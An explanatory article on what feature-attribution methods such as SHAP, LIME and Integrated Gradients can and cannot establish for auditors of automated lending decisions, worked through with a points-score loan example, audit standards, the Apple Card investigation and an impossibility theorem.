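# What explainability methods can establish for auditors of AI decisions, and how audit standards are set

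## What an auditor of an automated decision has to establish

Explainability methods produce explanations, which are human-readable accounts of why an AI model gave a particular output. Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI models to make decisions about people, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. An explanation might list the inputs that counted most in a decision, or describe a change that would have altered it. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that these methods mainly serve technical staff, who use them to understand and improve their own models. Companies now offer the explanations to auditors as well. Whether an explanation is good evidence depends on what the auditor is trying to establish.

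An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Auditing is much older than AI, and its basic vocabulary comes from standards such as *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for audits of how companies run themselves. ISO allows other uses of the guidelines if the auditors have the special competence the subject requires.

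### A refused loan

Take a lender that uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model reads three inputs: the applicant's income, existing debt and postcode. The lender does not give it the applicant's ethnicity. One applicant, with an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000, receives a refusal. To keep the arithmetic easy to check, suppose the model is a simple points score:

score = 50 + income (in £1,000s) − debt (in £1,000s) − 15 if the postcode is on a list of districts where many past borrowers defaulted

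The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. This applicant scores 50 + 30 − 12 − 15 = 53, losing the last 15 points for living in a listed district. The same person in an unlisted district would score 68 and get the loan. However, the lender writes to the applicant that their debts are too high, at 40% of income when its lending policy allows at most 35%.

Many credit models have far more inputs than this, and an auditor may never see the formula. But Górski reports that banks tend to settle for simpler models that are accurate enough, which specialists can read directly.

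### Criterion, evidence and conclusion

The audit criterion is the rule, claim or threshold against which the auditor judges the evidence. For the lender, it could be the company's lending policy, an anti-discrimination law, a contract or an industry standard. ISO counts information as audit evidence only if it is relevant to the criterion and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity, then draws a conclusion after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

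Explanations, like other audit evidence, must be relevant and verifiable. A chart of the most influential inputs is relevant to a rule against using postcodes, but has little bearing on a rule about approval rates. The auditor can verify the chart only by rerunning the method that produced it or testing its content some other way.

The criterion also has to be definite enough for a system to fail it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the lender complies, and rejects it only if the evidence crosses a threshold. The presumption determines who carries the burden of proof, and the threshold determines how often the auditor will accuse a lender that complies or clear one that does not. Some criteria need very little statistics. If postcode must never change a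 decision, two applications that differ only in postcode and receive different answers are enough to show a breach. To test a rule against unequal approval rates, the auditor needs a sample of applicants and a limit on how large the gap can be.

An auditor's conclusion can also become out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers audits of the developers of the most capable AI systems, proposes that findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop holding. The same reasoning applies to a lender that retrains its model every quarter. Audits also don't fix problems by themselves. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that they produce information on which somebody else has to act.

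### Who audits, and what they examine

The lender's own staff carry out an internal audit, while an independent firm hired by the lender carries out an external one. In a regulatory audit, a public authority, or someone acting for it, examines the lender under legal powers. These terms are not settled. ISO calls both certification firms and regulators "third-party" auditors, while Cen and Alur reserve that label for auditors the audited organisation did not hire, including journalists and non-profits. A certification firm hired by the lender is therefore third-party in ISO's terms but external in Cen and Alur's, so it helps to ask who hired the auditor, whatever the label.

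Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Diakopoulos would not call a product team's check of its own work an audit, and prefers "evaluation" or "assurance". Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. They found that the auditors' roles departed from the independence that older safety-critical industries expect, and that nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit approach without applying an existing one.

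Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of one decision establishes what values the lender entered for the applicant, the score, the cut-off on that day, and whether an employee intervened. An audit of the model examines how it behaves across all the applicants it might score. An audit of governance examines who at the company approved the list of districts, on what evidence, and what happens to complaints.

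A result at one of these levels does not carry over to another. The refusal might follow the lender's rules exactly even though the model treats a whole district unfairly, and branch staff might override a model that passes every test when they dislike an applicant. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor takes a partial or simplified object of study for the whole. Aerospace certification guards against this error by requiring the test to take place at the same level as the requirement, as Davis and colleagues describe, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

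### Five questions about the refusal

An auditor who takes up the loan case may want to know any of the following.

1. Which inputs influenced this refusal?
2. What change would have reversed it?
3. Does the model rely on a forbidden input, or on a proxy for one?
4. Is the reason the lender gave the real one?
5. Are outcomes unequal across groups?

The formula makes some of the answers easy. All three inputs influenced the score: income raised it by 30 points, debt lowered it by 12 and the postcode lowered it by 15. The decision would have been reversed if the applicant had lived in an unlisted district, owed £5,000 or earned £37,000. All these answers are correct, but an applicant would find some much more useful than others.

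An auditor cannot identify proxies from the formula alone. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait the model is not given. Ethnicity is not among the inputs, so the model cannot use it directly. But if one ethnic group makes up most of the population of the listed districts, the 15-point deduction falls mainly on that group. Górski warns of this danger in credit scoring, where apparently neutral data can bring race or gender into the result. To check for it, the auditor needs population figures for the districts, or the ethnicity of the applicants, which the lender may never have collected.

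To check for unequal outcomes, the auditor compares approval rates between groups. New York City's Local Law 144, one of the laws that Cen and Alur survey, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact in this way before first use and then every year. The test does not require an explanation of any single decision. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as separate from explainability, since outsiders can assess a system against a standard even when nobody can explain how it works. However, comparing approval rates does not settle the proxy question. The rates could be equal despite the deduction if applicants from the listed districts had higher incomes. They could also be unequal in a model that ignored postcodes, because incomes differ between groups.

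Explanations are relevant to the other four questions, and they differ in two ways. The first is scope. A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the model's decisions in general. An auditor needs a local explanation to find out what influenced a particular refusal, and usually a global one to find out whether the model relies on a proxy. The two can disagree without either being wrong. In Górski's example, a model puts half its weight on income overall, but credit history may have been decisive in one case. The second difference is whether the explanation comes from reading the model itself or has to be made separately. Anyone who can read the points formula already has an explanation of it, but a large neural network needs a post-hoc explanation, which someone makes by analysing the model after training. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model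 and can be wrong about it.

### What each level of access allows

How well an auditor can answer any of these questions depends on the access the lender gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets the auditor only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and internal computation, and forms of grey-box access fall in between. What the paper calls outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

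| Question | Black-box access | White-box access | Data and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs influenced the refusal? | Vary one input and watch the output | Trace the computation | Confirm the values the lender entered |
| What would have reversed it? | Search for changed inputs that win approval | Search more efficiently, or solve for them | Check the cut-off in force on the day |
| Forbidden input or proxy? | Measure the effect of postcode | Look for an internal stand-in for ethnicity | Measure how closely postcode tracks ethnicity |
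| Is the stated reason the real one? | Test cases where the stated reason and the model should part ways | Look for the stated rule in the computation | Compare the letter with logs and staff overrides |
| Unequal outcomes? | Run a representative set of applicants | Adds little | Count real decisions by group |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It provides evidence clearly attributable to the system itself, keeps the lender's trade secrets private, and lets the auditor test hypothetical applicants. The same test still works if the lender switches to another kind of model. Cen and Alur concede that black-box access cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

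Casper and colleagues think the minimum is far from enough. Because a system can receive an enormous number of different inputs, an auditor can find failures by querying it but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box explanation methods often fail to identify which inputs caused an output, and an adversary can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent.

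The disagreement is smaller than the title of the Casper paper suggests, since Cen and Alur also want further access where the audit question requires it. The access an auditor needs depends largely on how many possible inputs the system has. The loan model takes three inputs, with 100 levels of income, 100 levels of debt and 3,000 postcodes. That makes 30 million possible applications, and a computer could submit them all. An auditor who did so would know the model's output for every application without seeing the formula. Nobody can do this for a model that takes free text or a hundred financial variables.

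Even white-box access does not always show how a model reaches its decisions. A late draft of ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) separates two meanings of "black box": a closed box, from which one can obtain only outputs, and an opaque box, whose structure does not make its decision process intelligible. White-box access opens a closed box, but a model with millions of parameters usually stays opaque even after the company hands them all over, so the auditor still needs a method of analysis.

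### Rationale and justification

To judge whether the lender gave the real reason, an auditor can use the same draft's distinction between a rationale and a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification identifies reasons sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. ISO/IEC lets the word "explanation" cover both, so a company can call a document an explanation without committing itself to either. The distinction appeared earlier in research, including Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which describes a justification as an account of why a decision is good, but not necessarily of how anyone reached it.

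The lender's letter is a justification, because debts at 40% of income exceed the 35% ceiling and the lending policy makes that enough to refuse. But the formula contains no ceiling. An applicant with the same income and debts in an unlisted district scores 68 and gets a loan, in breach of the policy. If the refused applicant responds to the letter by paying the debts down to £10,000, which is 33% of income, the new score is 55 and the model refuses again. Debt did lower the applicant's score, but the rule cited in the letter had no part in the decision, and the letter omits the postcode, which lowered the score more than the debt did.

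The letter lacks faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation matches what the model actually does. An explanation can agree with the model's decisions without being faithful. For example, an auditor might check the 35% ceiling against 200 past decisions in which every applicant from a listed district happened to be above the ceiling and was refused, while everyone else was below it and was approved. The ceiling would reproduce all 200 decisions. On that sample it would have perfect "behavioural accuracy", ISO/IEC's term for the match between what an explanation would lead one to expect and what the system decided. To find out whether the model uses the ceiling or the district, the auditor needs applicants for whom the two would lead to different decisions, such as someone with low debts in a listed district.

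Górski argues persuasively that lenders should give consumers a justification in the legal sense, with facts, legal provisions and a chain of argument. We ask the same of judges, and nobody expects them to describe the neurons that fired during deliberation. Lists of weights mean little to applicants and do not help them act. The argument does not extend to auditors, whose needs Górski also counts as different. A sound argument about debt does not show an auditor whether postcode drove the refusal. The comparison with a judge is also weaker for auditors, because they can put the same application to the model again with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

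A justification is enough when the criterion is only whether the lender was entitled to refuse. If the law forbade any loan above the ceiling, the lender would be entitled to refuse whatever the model had computed. But most of the questions above are about causes, and for those the auditor needs the rationale.

A lender can give the wrong reason for a decision without intending to deceive, because the employee who writes the letters may work from the policy manual and never look at the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what a decision record has to preserve, makes the related point that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

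 For the loan, *Record Sufficiency* would have the lender keep the inputs, the rule it applied and the authority behind that rule.

With only one letter about one decision, the applicant can't easily notice the problem. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls this "explanation without evidence" and lists it as one way a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail: the person receives an explanation but cannot verify or challenge it. An auditor with black-box access can resubmit the application with £10,000 of debt, then with a different postcode, and see which change leads to approval.

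## How feature attribution is calculated and what the numbers mean

A feature attribution is a local, post-hoc explanation that gives each input to a model a number for its contribution to one output. Three widely used methods are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed these and related methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of assumptions. The numbers depend on choices the analyst makes before the calculation.

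One of these choices is the baseline, the reference input or population with which the method compares the case. The lender's points formula is simple enough for us to work out the baseline's effect by hand. Suppose the average applicant earns £35,000 and owes £10,000, and one applicant in five lives in a listed district. The average score is 50 + 35 − 10 − 3 = 72. The refused applicant scored 53, 19 points lower. Income accounts for 5 of those points, because the applicant earns £5,000 less than average, and debt accounts for 2. The postcode accounts for the other 12, because the applicant loses 15 points for it, compared with an average loss of 3.

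Suppose the analyst compares the applicant only with other people in listed districts, who earn £28,000 and owe £9,000 on average. Their average score is 54, so the gap to explain is −1. Income contributes +2, debt −3 and postcode nothing, because everyone in the comparison loses the same 15 points for postcode. Both sets of numbers are correct, so a lender could keep postcode out of its explanation by choosing the second baseline.

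### Shapley values and SHAP

In the points formula, each input adds or subtracts its own amount whatever the others are. In most models, the effect of one input depends on the rest, so its contribution depends on the order in which the analyst considers them. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem for players who earn a joint payoff in a cooperative game. He took every order in which the players could join, calculated how much the payoff changed when each one joined, and averaged each player's changes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea, treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

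The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when i becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The result is one number per input, in the same units as the model's output.

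Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once:

- The contributions add up to the whole payoff.
- Players with interchangeable roles get equal amounts.
- A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- When two games are added together, each player's contributions add too.

Lundberg and Lee proved a similar uniqueness result for attributions. However, it holds only for a fixed v, and an analyst can define v for a model in several ways. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that these definitions give very different results, and argued that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

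The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs have 8 possible subsets, while twenty have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond that. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead evaluates a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. A subset S gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)], where M is the number of inputs and C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Subsets with very few or nearly all of the inputs therefore count most. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, but results from a sample vary with the sample's size and with the seed, the number that fixes the computer's random draws. The experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100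 background cases and 500 draws of subsets for each explanation. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly.

### What it means to leave an input out

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to fill in the missing values to calculate v(S). The marginal method, also called interventional, draws these values from the whole population, independently of the known inputs. The conditional method, also called observational, draws them from people who share the known values.

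A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model receives an income index and a postcode index, and its score simply equals the income index. In the data, the two indexes are always equal. The average score is 6, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 5. An applicant with 4 on both indexes scores 4 and gets a refusal, so the gap to divide is −2. The expected scores are:

| Known inputs | Marginal | Conditional |
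|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Income only | 4 | 4 |
| Postcode only | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where the analyst knows only the postcode. Under the marginal method, the analyst draws incomes from everyone, and they average 6. Under the conditional method, the analyst draws incomes only from people whose postcode index is 4, all of whom have an income index of 4.

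Each feature's attribution is its average contribution across the two possible orders. If income comes first, it moves the expected score from 6 to 4 and postcode adds nothing under either method. If postcode comes first, the marginal method assigns 0 to postcode and −2 to income, while the conditional method assigns −2 to postcode and 0 to income.

| Method | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
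| Marginal | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Conditional | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The marginal numbers show that the model does not use postcode. The conditional numbers show that postcode carries information about the score, since anyone who knows an applicant's postcode index can work out the score exactly. If the auditor resubmits the application with a postcode index of 6, the score is still 4. Someone who read the conditional −1 as a penalty for postcode might wrongly expect the applicant to reach 5, and be approved, by moving to an average district.

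*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with the same structure to argue that the marginal method is correct. Their reasoning is causal. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, however income and postcode are related in the outside world, so leaving an input out should mean changing it while holding the others fixed. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is itself the correct quantity, and they warned other researchers against trying to "improve" it.

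Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub, and ranked each applicant's features by both the marginal and the conditional method. They then set the top-ranked features to their average values, one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking had credited features that made little or no difference to the model. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the marginal method for explaining a refusal by a particular model.

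It is harder to tell whether the postcode list acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The lender's model does not receive ethnicity, so the marginal method gives ethnicity a contribution of zero however closely the postcode list tracks it. The conditional method can give a nonzero contribution to a feature the model never receives. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, and the conditional method still gave it a share. They suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive trait, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can do this too.

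Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite mistake, in which an auditor concludes that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. Their diabetes model used only three of ten features, but the conditional method also assigned contributions to the other seven. A conditional contribution for ethnicity would give the auditor reason to look further, but it could come from the list of districts, from income differences between groups, or from both.

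Each method also has a practical weakness. The marginal method runs the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one whose monthly repayment exceeds the whole loan, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. The conditional method requires the analyst to know how the inputs vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically unknown, so analysts have to approximate it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the raw data directly can give every input an equal contribution, even if the model ignores most of them. This happens when nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, because any single value is then enough to identify the applicant, and whichever input comes first is credited with the whole gap.

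Researchers disagree on whether the conditional or marginal method should be the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* treats the conditional method as standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal one for tables of data such as credit records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. An auditor who receives a chart labelled only "SHAP values" therefore can't tell which method was used or what the values measure.

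### LIME's weighted local model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with black-box access. The analyst makes many altered copies of the case, submits them to the model, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. A linear model fitted to the results supplies the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

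Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f is the original model, x is the case and z is an altered copy. The list z′ records which parts of the case remain in the copy. D measures the distance between the copy and the case, and the width σ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complicated explanations, for instance by ruling out any with more than K features. The output is a short list of features with their weights in the simple model.

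Such a list can reveal a flaw that a model's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

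The analyst chooses the distance measure, the width, the number of copies, the number of features to keep and the seed. The width can determine whether an input gets any weight at all. Suppose the analyst explains the yes-or-no decision on the refused loan, keeping the postcode fixed and varying income and debt. If the copies differ from the original by at most £2,000 on each input, their scores run from 49 to 57. These are all below the cut-off of 60, so the model refuses every copy and LIME gives income and debt no weight. If the copies differ by up to £10,000, the model approves some of them and both inputs get a weight.

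The result also depends on which output the analyst explains. An unpenalized linear fit to the score would find the same two weights at either width, because the score itself is linear.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear explanation that fits if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. The analyst can check how well the simple model reproduces the original model's outputs for the altered copies and report the result alongside the explanation. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weighting. LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and with those settings the contributions may not add up to the model's output. Kernel SHAP is in effect LIME with the weights that produce Shapley values.

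### Integrated Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. As a measure of an input's importance, it can miss an effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input produced the entire rise.

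Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, the full rise. In practice, the computer adds up the gradients at a number of steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation model needed up to 1,000.

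The analyst needs access to the model's gradients, so ordinary black-box access is not enough. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method does not apply to models built from decision trees, which have no usable gradients. It suits images and text better than some parts of a loan application. For example, a district is either on the lender's list or not, but the method's straight line would pass through hypothetical applicants whose district is only half listed.

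The baseline matters here as much as it does for SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. A loan application has no obvious equivalent. An applicant with no income and no debt in an unlisted district would score 50, and it is hard to see why that applicant should be considered neutral.

Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both results are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline.

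Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they share a baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

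The developers of integrated gradients argued that its mathematical properties uniquely justified it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those claims. The paper gives four new sets of conditions that do single out the method, but only within a defined class of methods. As with SHAP, the uniqueness depends on choices the analyst has already made.

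### What an attribution establishes

In SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. When the baseline is a population, the difference is measured from the model's average output for that population. When the calculation uses sampling or a limited number of steps, the total or the individual contributions may be slightly off.

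An auditor can test completeness with very little access, by adding up the contributions and comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs. Passing the test does not show that the analyst divided that difference in the way the audit question requires. In the income and postcode example, contributions of −2 and 0 pass, and so do −1 and −1, because both pairs add up to −2.

The second property is linearity. As Bilodeau and colleagues define it, if a model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, then each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP both have this property. When the model is a weighted sum, each contribution equals the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so the auditor can recover the true weight by dividing the contribution by that difference. In the loan example,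 debt contributed −2 points and the applicant owed £2,000 more than average, which gives the correct weight of −1 point per £1,000. The division fails for an applicant whose debt is exactly average, because the contribution is then zero whatever the weight.

The conditional version of SHAP does not recover the weights in this way, because it splits credit among correlated inputs. For richer models, such as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at how the model responds to a change in its inputs.

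An auditor reproducing a result for a linear model may come across a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's paper. It gives the model's constant term as the starting value to which the contributions are added. For the loan, that would be 50, and adding −5, −2 and −12 gives 31. The starting value has to be the average output, 72, which gives the correct score of 53.

| | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
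|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Gradients |
| What the numbers are | Shares of the gap from a baseline | Weights in a simple local model | Shares of the gap from a baseline |
| Main choices | Reference population; marginal or conditional | How to alter the case; distance measure; width | Reference input; path |
| Settings to record | Number of samples; seed | Number of copies; features kept; seed | Number of steps |

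Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which covers these choices along with the exact output explained, the definition of each feature and any known weaknesses. Their example is a credit model with 14 input columns that predicts the probability of default. The report on it names the marginal version of TreeSHAP and a baseline of 1,000 cases from the training data, and discloses a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. It describes the computation as exact, with no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 cases, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different numbers, so an auditor also needs the list of cases to reproduce them.

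### A test with correlated inputs

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino tested how well popular methods handle correlated inputs. Both work in the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division, and they published the analysis on Bank Underground, a blog where staff share views that are not necessarily the Bank's.

Cickovic and Serafino generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset.

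Cickovic and Serafino then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when the analyst shuffles a feature's values. They compared each ranking with the ranking of the weights that had generated the data, and reported the agreement for the top ten features. They repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

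With independent features, the agreement was close to 1 (a perfect match). With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Top-three features often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no importance moved up. A lender normally has only one dataset, so it would not know whether its own run had high or low agreement.

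These results are a serious warning, but they do not show that the methods misdescribed the models. The "true" ranking came from the process that generated the data, and a fitted model can learn something different. If two inputs are correlated, a model may predict well while relying mostly on the less important one. An explanation that described this model accurately would then disagree with the "true" ranking.

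Chen and colleagues found this kind of divergence in a test with gene data. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional method recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal method, even though the marginal method follows the model more closely. So the Bank Underground test is stronger evidence against using attributions to learn what causes defaults than against using them to learn what a model does.

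Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features, such as those describing credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one contribution for each group. In the income and postcode example, both methods then give the same result, a combined contribution of −2. But this figure doesn't show whether the postcode contributed, which an auditor would need to know to enforce a ban on using postcodes. They also suggest changing the inputs in a structured way and observing the output, which suits that audit better.

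### The Apple Card case

Cickovic and Serafino use the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019, to illustrate an outcome that attribution methods struggle to explain. Women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. The case began that November, when a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference.

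The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

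The couples who complained often shared bank accounts but typically had different credit scores. In some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one. At the regulator's request, Goldman Sachs explained its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator, citing factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. The regulator judged that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

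The case is therefore a better example of a question that attribution could not have settled than of attribution failing to uncover discrimination. Gender was not an input, so the marginal version of SHAP would have given it zero whether or not women were worse off. The regulator answered the question by comparing outcomes for similar applicants.

The regulator did find faults in customer service and transparency. Federal law required reasons only for refusals, so customers with surprisingly low limits did not automatically get an explanation. They also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule Goldman Sachs dropped soon after the complaints. The regulator cautioned that its findings did not prove access to credit was equal in general. Income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender that uses only lawful factors can still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

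## Conclusions that feature attributions do not support

An attribution of zero for income does not show that the model ignores income, or that a refused applicant would still have been refused with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably support such conclusions unless the auditor already knows a good deal about the model. The problem can arise even in a model with a single input.

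### Four models and one applicant

In this example, two models each give a probability of approval based only on the applicant's income. Half of the baseline population earns £20,000 and the other half £60,000. The applicant earns £40,000. Model A gives everyone a probability of 0.5. Model B gives a probability of 0 for incomes up to £35,000, and the probability then rises linearly to 1 at £45,000 and remains 1 for higher incomes.

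With one input, completeness alone determines the attribution, which must equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output for the baseline. Under Model A, that is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Model B gives 0 at £20,000 and 1 at £60,000, so its baseline average is 0.5. The applicant is halfway up the slope and also gets 0.5, so the attribution is again 0. But another £2,000 of income would raise the applicant's probability to 0.7 under Model B and leave it unchanged under Model A.

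A large attribution is no easier to interpret. Model C matches Model B up to £45,000, then falls back to 0 at £60,000, as it might if the lender treated high declared incomes as a sign of fraud. Model D gives 0.5 to anyone earning between £35,000 and £45,000, and its output falls on either side of that range, reaching 0 at £20,000 and £60,000.

| Model | Output at £20,000 | Output at £40,000 | Output at £60,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of £2,000 more |
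|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The attribution separates A and B from C and D, but answering the applicant's question requires separating A and D from B and C. With only one input, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same figures because both are complete, and the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP makes no difference.

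### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues state the auditor's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's output stays the same when this applicant's income changes within a small range, for example £5,000 either way. The alternative is that the output varies significantly. The test uses only the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null.

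Sensitivity and specificity describe how good the test is. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when the model does respond to income, and specificity is the probability of not rejecting it when the model doesn't. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who rejects the null at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two figures add up to 1 however often they reject at random.

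The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any test based on it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the test is no better than random guessing. Both figures are guarantees, meaning the level the auditor can count on whichever model in the class the lender happens to use. The same bound applies if the auditor asks about direction, that is, whether the probability of approval rises or falls with income. Bilodeau and colleagues call this the recourse task, because an applicant needs the answer to know what to change. They call the first question the spurious features task, since it can show whether a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an image.

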